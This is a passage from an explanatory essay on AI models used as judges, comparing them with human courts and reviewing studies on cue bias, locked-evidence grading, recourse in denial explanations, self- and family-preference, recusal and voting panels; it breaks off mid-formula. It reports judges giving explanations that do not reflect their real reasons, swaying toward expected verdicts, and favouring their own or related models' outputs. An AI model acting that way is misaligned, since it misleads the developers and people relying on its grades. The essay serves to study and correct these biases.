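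The published article adds a study of judges who delegate the writing of reasons, much as some judges have law clerks write their opinions. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases. The nearest AI equivalent is a reward model that returns a number while a separate language model writes the explanation. The explanation is therefore only a guess at why the reward model gave that score.

A larger study found a smaller benefit. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden how much an eyewitness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Some had to give reasons for and against before answering. Professional and lay judges both showed little bias to begin with, and giving reasons had only a small effect, limited to the professionals.

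Reasons written after a decision can completely hide a bias from readers. Liu describes a 2016 experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which judges convicted a defendant more readily if he showed no sympathy for his victim, a fact with no legal relevance. After reaching a verdict, the judges wrote reasons that discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's attitude. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges under improper influence may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

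### When accountability helps

Psychologists study the same question more broadly, as accountability, the expectation that you will have to justify your decisions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces cognitive biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Summarising the findings for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

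Having to give reasons helps only when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience, respect that audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend anything they have already said or done. They then try to anticipate reasonable objections. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view. If they have already committed themselves, they put most of their effort into working out why they are right, and their views become more extreme.

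Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates better calibrated and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. They also list studies in which it made people stick with failing investments and pay attention to barely relevant information. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability reduces bias only if it begins before the task and the bias comes from neglecting relevant information or from not attending to one's own decision process. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that accountability had no significant effect on people's tendency to judge moral character by their own interests.

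An AI judge has no reputation to protect, so it is unclear how much of this psychology applies to it. But the results suggest three precautions a developer could test: collecting the judge's reasons before its verdict, not revealing which verdict the developer expects, and never asking the judge to defend a verdict it has already given. The second looks worthwhile because the sycophancy that Kim and Khashabi measured resembles people's tendency to shift towards the views of an audience they know.

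Tetlock and Mellers also discuss whether to hold people accountable for their process or their results. Organisations that assess how analysts reach conclusions may get a show of rigour put on for superiors. Those that assess only results invite people to manipulate the measure. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, for example, shifted the timing of shipments because their bonuses required earnings to rise every year. The developer of an AI judge has the same choice. Rewarding the judge for explanations that reviewers like may produce explanations that merely please them, while rewarding it only for correct verdicts leaves it free to explain them in any way.

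### Reasoning first in AI judges

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared prompts for AI judges on tasks such as detecting harmful replies and successful attacks on a chatbot's safeguards. Of the 37 initial models, 30 could produce the required format reliably enough to continue. The basic prompt required an explanation and then a verdict. The judges did slightly worse on average with a variant that put the verdict first, and the losses were clearest among smaller models.

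More elaborate reasoning had mixed effects. A chain-of-thought prompt, which guides the model through intermediate steps, worked best for models with at least 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o achieved the highest overall score with this prompt, an F1 of 0.96. Most of the smaller models did better with simpler prompts, as did GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A self-assessment prompt produced longer outputs and generally worse, less consistent verdicts.

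Biskupski and Kleber also read a sample of the explanations and rated up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ as high quality. The figure was 80% to 86% for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, whose explanations sometimes didn't match its verdict. One person labelled all 534 test items. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 32-billion-parameter threshold may not hold for newer ones. The study measured accuracy, not bias, and a judge can become more accurate overall while remaining just as easy to sway with an irrelevant cue.

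### Cue invariance and five kinds of label

Tapwal and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant cues by giving judges a document and two summaries. They labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by a traditional program that copies sentences from the source. These labels aren't evidence of quality, so they should change neither the verdict nor the explanation.

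They call this property cue invariance. Let X be the texts, C the cue, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation, and let φ be anything measurable about the explanation, such as how far it praises detail. A judge is cue-invariant if

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The first equation requires that showing the cue doesn't change the probability of any ranking, and the second requires that it doesn't change the explanation's average properties. A judge can satisfy both and still give poor explanations, so Tapwal and colleagues treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

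They used five conditions:

- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: each summary has its correct label.
- Flip: the two labels are the wrong way round.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that convey nothing about them.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and decides again.

In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Even the "Truth" labels, which attributed the first summary to the language model and the second to the traditional program, were therefore arbitrary. Two people who checked 100 pairs judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties. The five judges were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each chose the first summary in 1,000 comparisons when it gave only a verdict and a brief explanation. The judges could declare a tie, but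 none ever did.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

All five judges fail the first equation badly, but the reason is much less clear. If they favoured whichever summary had the language-model label, flipping the labels should have shifted them toward the second summary, but they shifted toward the first again. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their content.

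The paper's main measure hides this. It takes the net movement towards the side the label favours (F), towards the other side (O) and into ties (T), and calculates

anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

When the labels were flipped, Mistral chose the first summary 1,000 times, up from 550. This shift was away from the favoured side, so the anchoring score is zero, and Tapwal and colleagues describe the effect as negligible even though at least 450 verdicts changed. A developer who uses this test should also report the share of verdicts that changed in any direction.

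In the Reveal-After condition, the judges revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues attribute this to the labels. But Mistral chose the first summary every time under both the flipped and the correct labels, and still revised 76% of its verdicts when one set replaced the other, which a preference for a label can't explain. Being asked to decide again may have been enough to make the judge change its verdict, much as a follow-up message swayed the models in Kim and Khashabi's tests. Repeating the original labels at the second stage would test this.

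The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between the blind and labelled versions as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. The averages were between 0.75 and 0.81. These imply average cosine similarities of −0.5 or lower, which is surprising for two explanations of the same choice between the same texts. The figures suggest heavy rewriting, but their size is hard to interpret.

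A second measure recorded whether an explanation's language was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. The share closer to the favoured label was about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three. Even Mistral's share is below half, so this is poor evidence that the explanations followed the labels. But the rewriting shows that the same judge can justify the same choice between the same texts in quite different words, so reviewers have reason to be careful with any single explanation.

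### Locking the evidence

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which separates the evidence from the verdict:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Every note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The system locks the notes, so the judge can't edit them or add new evidence.
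3. Using only the locked notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. The system adds up the weighted scores and ranks the summaries, and the judge writes a one-sentence justification that refers to the locked notes.

The total for summary i is

total(i) = Σ w(c) × score(c, i)

where w(c) is the weight of criterion c. Applied to the two answers about f(2) from the start, the accuracy note on the long answer would quote the line where 9 × 2 becomes 16. With invented scores, that answer might get 0 for accuracy, 5 for completeness, 1 for conciseness and 4 for fluency, a total of 10. The short correct answer might get 5, 4, 5 and 4, a total of 18. Equal weights carry a risk here, because a concise and fluent wrong answer could collect up to 15 points out of 20 with nothing for accuracy.

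They compared this procedure with the plain prompt and with a prompt that told the judge to consider the same four criteria but locked nothing.

| Measure, range across the five judges | Plain prompt | Criteria, no locking | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Shift to the favoured summary under "Truth" labels | 29–49 points | 55–71 points | 0–1 point |
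| Verdicts revised after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift to a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift to a summary in a more confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

Unlocked criteria look worse than no criteria. Judges using them shifted a lot under "Truth" labels, partly because they began with many ties and so had more verdicts that could change. Gemma ended up choosing the favoured summary 680 times with the criteria and 1,000 times without them. But padding and a confident tone also swayed judges with unlocked criteria more than judges without criteria, perhaps because a list of criteria offers more places to give credit for style.

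This isn't a clean test of reasoning before the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria prompt as reasoning first, but its template lists the verdict before the explanation, so a judge that followed the template would have given its verdict before writing any reasons. The result does show that naming good criteria in the prompt doesn't protect a judge from irrelevant cues.

Locking had a large effect on every measure, mostly by making the judges declare ties. A tie was the right answer for nearly all these pairs, but a judge that couldn't tell good answers from bad ones would also declare ties, and one that always did so would be perfectly cue-invariant. Developers should therefore check separately that a locked judge still picks the better answer when there is one. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not behave like the much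 larger ones that developers use for important evaluations.

Locking also leaves a way for bias to enter, because the template shows the labels while the judge is writing its notes. A biased judge could still quote the best lines of one summary and the worst of the other. Hiding the labels is a simpler remedy. Locking is more useful against cues that a developer can't remove without changing the answer, such as its tone.

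Locked notes let a reviewer, including a second judge on appeal, check whether the quoted passages exist and whether the scores follow from them. A developer can also test faithfulness by replacing one note with its opposite and checking whether the score changes.

### Reasons that the losing party can use

An explanation can be true and faithful but too incomplete to help the person who lost. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies explanations that language models generate when a rule-based system denies a request. In one example, based on US public housing rules, a family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B's explanation correctly cites the family's assets but doesn't mention the home. The family reduces its assets, applies again, and is turned down because of the home.

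Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial, while the applicant still asks for the same thing. Let Δ be the set of cited facts that the applicant may change, and let each reason R be a smallest set of facts that guarantees a denial by itself. Then

the explanation gives recourse ⇔ Δ contains at least one fact from every R

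The family's two reasons are {assets} and {home}. An explanation must cite at least one fact from each reason, so citing only the assets fails, while citing both the assets and the home is enough. If all the reasons share a fact, citing any one reason in full is enough, because it includes the shared fact.

The same logic applies to a party who disputes the facts. Even if the family refuted the stated reason by proving that the agency had miscounted its assets, the family would still lose. A party can contest a decision effectively only if the explanation lists every independent ground for it.

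The study covers seven rule systems, which control access to computer systems or decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Because the rules are exact, Arunkumar could compute every reason for every denial and check 141,750 explanations from 20 models. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of denials with several reasons had no single reason that gave recourse.

Three AI judges then rated a sample of 2,800 explanations of such denials on a five-point scale for whether the stated reasons were true and whether acting on them would work. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random explanation that offers recourse higher than a random one that doesn't, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

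| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would acting on this work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges approved so many explanations mainly because the question was too easy. Most explanations did cite a rule that applied, and a judge asked whether the stated reasons are true has no reason to look for missing ones. An exact computer check of whether the explanation named a real reason did no better than the judges, with an AUROC of 0.49. The judges were also lenient, since their ratings barely tracked even that check. Asking about the outcome worked much better for two of the three judges, but a developer without exact answers to compare with wouldn't have known that Qwen was the weak one.

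The quality of the explanations depended on the model and the number of reasons for the denial. When a denial had several reasons, the five commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, while the open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23% to 70%. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Adding a sentence that asked for every applicable rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%. Three smaller models averaged 95% when they were given the full list of reasons, computed from the rules.

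Asking those three models what the applicant should change made almost no difference. Following their advice exactly reversed the denial only 17% to 21% of the time. Recourse validity is a lenient standard because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial, even a change it never suggests.

Arunkumar notes that a full explanation of a refused access request reveals more about the rules to an attacker. For the same reason, a developer may want to show a judge's full explanations only to reviewers and to people whose own work the judge has graded, and not to a policy in training.

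An AI judge that grades essays or programs has no exact rules from which to compute its reasons, but a developer can run a similar test. If the judge's stated reason for rejecting a program is that it crashes on empty input, the developer can fix the crash and resubmit the program with no other changes. A second rejection means the stated reason was incomplete or didn't decide the verdict. An acceptance is good evidence for the reason only if the judge also rejects the original program again when it is resubmitted, because otherwise the verdict may have changed by chance.

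## Recusing a judge with a conflict of interest

A developer who asks a model to grade its own answers makes it a judge in its own cause. The main worry is self-preference, where a judge favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias towards the outputs of related models. To set a rule for removing such judges, known as recusal, the developer has to decide how close a relation must be to disqualify a judge, and whether the replacement will be any fairer.

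### Degrees of relation

A judge is most closely related to the model that wrote an answer when the two are the same model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Models in one family, such as the large and small versions of Llama, have different weights, but their developer built them with similar data and methods. A judge can also be related to another company's model if that model trained on text the judge wrote. Two models with no known link may also behave alike. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues in which judges favoured models that were functionally similar to them.

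*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how training data affects a judge's grades. In its experiments, one model writes training text, a student model learns from it, and a judge grades the student. The leakage score measures how much extra favour a judge shows the student linked to that judge.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training text | Average leakage score |
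|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, and reused the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's preferences passed through two rounds of training, from judge to writer and from writer to student. The score was still about seven times as high as for a judge from a different series of the writer's family. A recusal rule based on brand names could therefore exclude a judge with a weak conflict and keep one with a strong conflict. A rule based on training data would work better, but developers of commercial models rarely disclose that data.

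### Favour or good judgement

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models compare summaries of news articles, including summaries they had written themselves. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. But a model that writes better summaries than other models ought to prefer its own, so choosing them often doesn't prove bias.

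Suppose judge P scores two answers, one written by its own model and one by another model, and several outside judges score the same two answers.

| | P's own answer | The other model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 9 | 6 |
| Outside judges, average | 7.5 | 5.5 |

P scores its own answer three points higher than the other one. The outside judges also prefer it, by two points, so most of the gap is probably quality. Comparing judges on the same answer removes quality from the calculation, and it shows that P gives its own answer 1.5 points more than the outside judges do. Half a point of that is ordinary generosity, because P also gives the other answer half a point more than they do. The remaining favour is

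(9 − 7.5) − (6 − 5.5) = 1

A regression makes the same calculation for thousands of scores at once:

score = quality of the answer + generosity of the judge + β × related + error

where "related" is 1 if the judge and the author belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The family term β is the favour left over after the regression has accounted for good answers and generous judges. It equals 1 in the example.

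*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of this to yes-or-no verdicts by three AI judges on whether chatbots responded acceptably to requests that could put children at risk. Across 7,489 decisions, β was −0.35 on the log-odds scale, so the odds that a judge rejected a response were about 30% lower when it came from the judge's own family. If an unrelated judge would reject a response 30% of the time, a related one would reject it about 23% of the time. Adjusting for this difference hardly changed how the chatbots compared with each other.

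Questions with known answers offer another way to separate favour from quality, because researchers can look only at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this isn't enough. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and will then pick its own wrong answer fairly often by chance. They therefore swap in a wrong answer from another model and ask the judge again:

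self-preference = average of [P(J picks its own wrong answer) − P(J picks K's wrong answer)]

Here J is the judge and K is another model that failed the same question. J compares each model's wrong answer with the same correct answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, so self-preference accounts for only about 20 points of the 54.1%. That estimate is based on just 20 problems. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own wrong answers slightly less often than other models'.

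For tasks without a known answer, Roytburg and colleagues had other AI models decide which response was worse. They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference on average. In the rerun of the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own inferior summary than another model's. Some larger models still clearly favoured themselves. Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 65 points to 23.

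This method probably underestimates family preference. Its matching rule lets K be any other model that failed the question, including one from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen answers equally, subtracting its preference for another Qwen model would give zero.

### Family preference in a panel of judges

Awuni and colleagues designed their study to measure family preference directly, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own text. If the verdict changed with the order, each answer received half a win.

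| Family | Wins from its own family's judge | Wins from the other three judges | Family preference | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | 0 points |

Qwen and Yi show the same bias toward their own model families when different judges are compared on the same family's answers. Comparing how often each judge votes for its own family with how often it votes for the others makes Qwen look badly biased and Yi perfectly fair, but only because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. On average, judges favored their own family by 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

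Even this comparison slightly overstates the favouritism, because the outside judges also favour their own families. When a Gemma judge favours Gemma, for example, each extra win it gives Gemma is taken from one of the other three families. With four judges, this effect accounts for a quarter of the gap, so an average judge gives its own family about five points more than a neutral judge would.

Order effects work in the opposite direction. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and splitting the win in those pairs discards any family preference they contained. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the preference was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a better estimate, because the stable pairs come disproportionately from the judges least sensitive to order.

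The family preference stayed about the same size when the regression controlled for quality, length and similarity of style. Adding human preferences also made little difference, but these labels are a weak check on quality because the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the answers they compared.

Only familiarity made much difference. For each answer, the researchers calculated the probability that the judge would assign to its wording. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. Adding this probability to the regression cut the family term by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore cause much of the judges' preference for their own family, but better answers might also be more predictable. Testing this would require an experiment that changes only the predictability.

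### Self-preference in medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer commercial models on medical questions. They took 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked an online service, and had eight models answer all of them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The same eight models then ranked the eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The order of the answers was random. With rank 1 as the best, the measure of self-preference is

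favour = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The researchers repeated the test under several conditions.

| Condition | Average favour, in positions |
|---|---|
| 620 questions, names hidden, five grading criteria | 1.22 |
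| 100 of the questions, names hidden, no criteria | 1.26 |
| 200 of the questions, names hidden | 1.24 |
| The same 200 questions, names shown | 1.15 |
| 200 simulated consultations, names hidden | 0.53 to 0.62, depending on length |

Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference to the bias, so the criteria don't seem to cause it. They don't prevent it either. Ansari and colleagues cite Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), who found that judges still favour themselves when they apply fully objective yes-or-no criteria.

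GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest self-preference, ranking its own answers 2.94 positions higher than outside judges did, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the weakest, at 0.32. These figures are hard to compare because the best answers have little room to move up. Outside judges already gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its score of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, about 1.0. The model ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers.

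GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answer a low score and the other answers even lower ones. That is why the example with judge P had to subtract the judge's generosity.

The study does not yet compare the judges' rankings with those of human experts, because the physicians' review was incomplete. One judge might occasionally be right to rank its own answer higher than the other seven models do, but that could hardly explain why all eight did so, since their answers can't all be underrated.

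### Studies that find little or none

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models choose story elements rather than write. Each model made 30 sets of 20 elements, drawn from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each then rated all 300 sets on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one. The models' choices differed enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

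Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. A regression that accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge estimated self-preference at 0.18 points. The estimate was 0.003 points after excluding two judges that had given nearly everything the same few scores.

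However, when Chae and colleagues let the effect vary by judge, they found no significant average effect but large differences between judges. Some judges may favour themselves while others do the reverse, which an average near zero would hide.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report this kind of split in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts, and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of answers of almost equal quality. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, and control pairs that included only other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a given answer in the control pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures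 were 19.3% and 42.2%.

Unlike the medical study, this design can't show how other judges rate the judge's own answer, because the control pairs never contain it. If most judges score LongCat's style highly but the two scoring models don't reward it, LongCat will appear to favour itself even if it only scores that style as most judges do. Similarly, Sonnet could appear to underrate itself if most judges mark its style down and the two scoring models don't.

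The evidence is easier to reconcile if much of self-preference is a preference for familiar text. Self-preference appears when judges read prose, even without names, and it disappeared on average when Chae and colleagues gave judges only selections from a shared list. It also shrinks in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, where the judge's confusion accounts for most of the votes. But no single experiment has compared these explanations on the same judges and answers, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

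### What hiding the author can do

Blinding, which means removing names and other labels before the judge reads an answer, is the easiest remedy. It protects against bias from the labels themselves. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally when their source was hidden. They labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9, while those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5. The true source made no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own.

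In the medical study, naming the authors had a small effect in the other direction, reducing self-preference by 0.09 positions. The two results can both be right, because the phrase "your own selection" identifies the model as the author, while "GPT-5.6 Terra" does so only if the model knows its own name. Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial judges gave higher scores to blog posts labeled "Claude" and lower scores to posts labeled "Gemini".

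Developers should hide labels, since removing them takes almost no effort. But names were already hidden when Ansari and colleagues measured a self-preference of 1.22 positions, so hiding them does not remove a judge's bias toward its own writing. A developer could also have another model rewrite every answer in one style. The rewriting might introduce errors, and it would give every answer the rewriting model's style. A judge related to that model might favour this style, but the advantage would be the same for every answer.

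Changing how the judge compares answers may also help. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly self-preferring judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. This cut the judges' measured bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't reliably reduce bias and sometimes raised it slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects, increasing self-preference in some Qwen models.

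### Disclosure, exclusion and adjustment

In court, disclosure means the judge tells the parties about a connection so that they can object. The equivalent for an evaluation is to publish which model judged and how it is related to the models it graded. This doesn't change the verdicts, but it lets readers discount a result that depends on the judge's bias. Disclosure is much less useful in training, because the verdicts change the policy's parameters whether or not anyone reads the disclosure.

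Statistical adjustment subtracts a judge's estimated preference for a related model's answers from the win rate it gives them. If a Gemma judge gives Gemma's answers 54.3% of the wins and the estimated preference is 8.4 percentage points, the adjusted figure is 45.9%, which is the average from the outside judges. A developer who already has outside verdicts on every case can use those instead. Adjustment saves work when outside judges grade a sample and the related judge grades the rest. It corrects only the average and can't show which wins were undeserved.

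| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A reader's trust in the result | Every biased verdict |
| Blinding | The effect of names and labels | Favour for familiar writing |
| Exclusion | The excluded judge's favour | Any favour in the replacement |
| Adjustment | The average favour in a ranking | Errors in individual verdicts |

Of these options, only exclusion deals with individual verdicts without requiring anyone to identify what the judge is responding to. It is also the most burdensome when good judges are scarce.

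### Whether the replacement is neutral

Recusal is enough only if the replacement judge doesn't have a similar bias, and choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee that. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can read images each write captions for 4,500 images and then score every model's captions. They rescaled the scores to remove differences in the judges' generosity and the captions' quality, and found that all 12 models favoured their own captions.

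The models also favoured some of the others. Four of them build on Qwen language models, although not all four come from Qwen's developer, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave each other were higher than the rescaling would predict. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that had reused parts of its training data or data derived from it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 come from different companies with no declared connection, yet they strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues can't say why, because the companies don't disclose enough about how they trained the models.

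Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-VL2 as the judge of GPT-4o's captions satisfies a recusal rule but leaves much of the problem in place. *Preference Leakage* gives the same warning about training data. Many developers train on text from a few leading models, so a policy may have learned from its supposedly independent judge.

A developer can test a proposed replacement before appointing it. The test is the same as in the example with judge P, but with the candidate in place of P and the policy's answers in place of P's own. If the candidate scores the policy's answers higher than several other judges do, by more than its general leniency explains, it has a conflict even if nobody can trace the cause. The test won't reveal favouritism that all the judges share or errors that unrelated models have in common.

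The relation between the judge and the policy can also change over time. A policy trained on a judge's preferences will learn to write outputs that the judge rates highly, so the developer should repeat the test during training.

### When the conflicted judge is the best one available

Excluding a judge can replace a small bias with a larger number of ordinary errors. Suppose a developer compares model A with model B on many questions, and B's answer is better on 55% of them. A capable judge from A's family makes errors on 10% of the pairs, in both directions equally, and then gives A another five points out of favour. Its verdicts give A

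0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 51%

of the wins, so it names the wrong model as better. A weaker judge with no connection to either model makes errors on 20% of the pairs. It gives A

0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 47%

and names the right model. Yet the capable judge is wrong on at most 15% of the individual pairs, and the weaker judge is wrong on 20%. Random errors cancel out in a ranking and favour doesn't, so the developer should exclude the related judge when comparing models. When each verdict matters separately, for example in deciding whether a particular answer is safe to use, the related judge may still be the better choice.

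*CAREBench* gives some idea of how much recusing a judge might reduce agreement with human raters. Its final grade combines three judges, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight, although the benchmark also grades Opus's own responses. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with human raters by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With their chosen weights, kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.52 between two groups of parents. Giving all three judges equal weight reduced it to 0.50. Part of that drop may be because the researchers chose the weights to fit the human ratings. Removing Opus altogether would probably have reduced agreement further.

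Courts address the same difficulty through the necessity exception, or rule of necessity, which lets a judge with a conflict of interest hear a case when no judge without one is available. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court relied on it to decide a dispute about federal judges' pay. Every federal judge, including the justices, had a financial interest in the result, so disqualifying them all would have left the parties without a court. The rule treats a conflict of interest as a lesser harm than leaving the case undecided.

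An AI developer can rarely make such a strong claim, because alternatives usually exist and the developer can test them. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a judge's ability and its fairness. When one answer was plainly better, the self-preferring LongCat identified it 87% of the time, and the nearly neutral Grok-4-Fast did so 85% of the time. If those estimates are right, losing two points of accuracy to remove most of the bias is worthwhile for most purposes.

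A developer who relies on necessity should therefore show that the other available judges do worse on questions with known answers, by enough to outweigh the measured favour the conflicted judge shows its relatives. The exception should cover only the questions on which those other judges fail. The developer should still hide the labels and disclose the connection, and should leave any ranking of the judge's relatives against other models to outside judges, even weaker ones.

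## Panels, shared errors and collusion

A developer who doubts an AI judge can add more judges and let them vote, rather than replace it. In courts, juries often have twelve members and appeal judges usually sit in panels, so one member with an odd view of the case can't decide it alone. Verga and colleagues made the case for AI panels in 2024. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that they found panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges across six datasets. The idea is that models from different companies make different mistakes, so the majority will usually be right.

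### What a vote gains when errors are independent

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If voters are instead usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry calls the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems.

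Let K be an odd number of judges and e the error rate of each. If their errors are independent, the probability that exactly k judges are wrong is

P(k wrong) = C(K, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(K − k)

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from K. For five judges who each err 20% of the time, the chance that three are wrong is 5.12%, that four are wrong 0.64%, and that all five are wrong 0.03%. The majority therefore errs in 5.8% of cases.

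Real cases differ in difficulty, and an answer that fools one judge is more likely to fool the next. The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each case its own error probability, which all the judges share. The probability varies around the average e, and the error correlation ρ measures by how much. At ρ = 0 every case is equally hard. Near ρ = 1, almost every case fools either all the judges or none of them. The formula becomes

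P(k wrong) = C(K, k) × B(k + a, K − k + b) / B(a, b)

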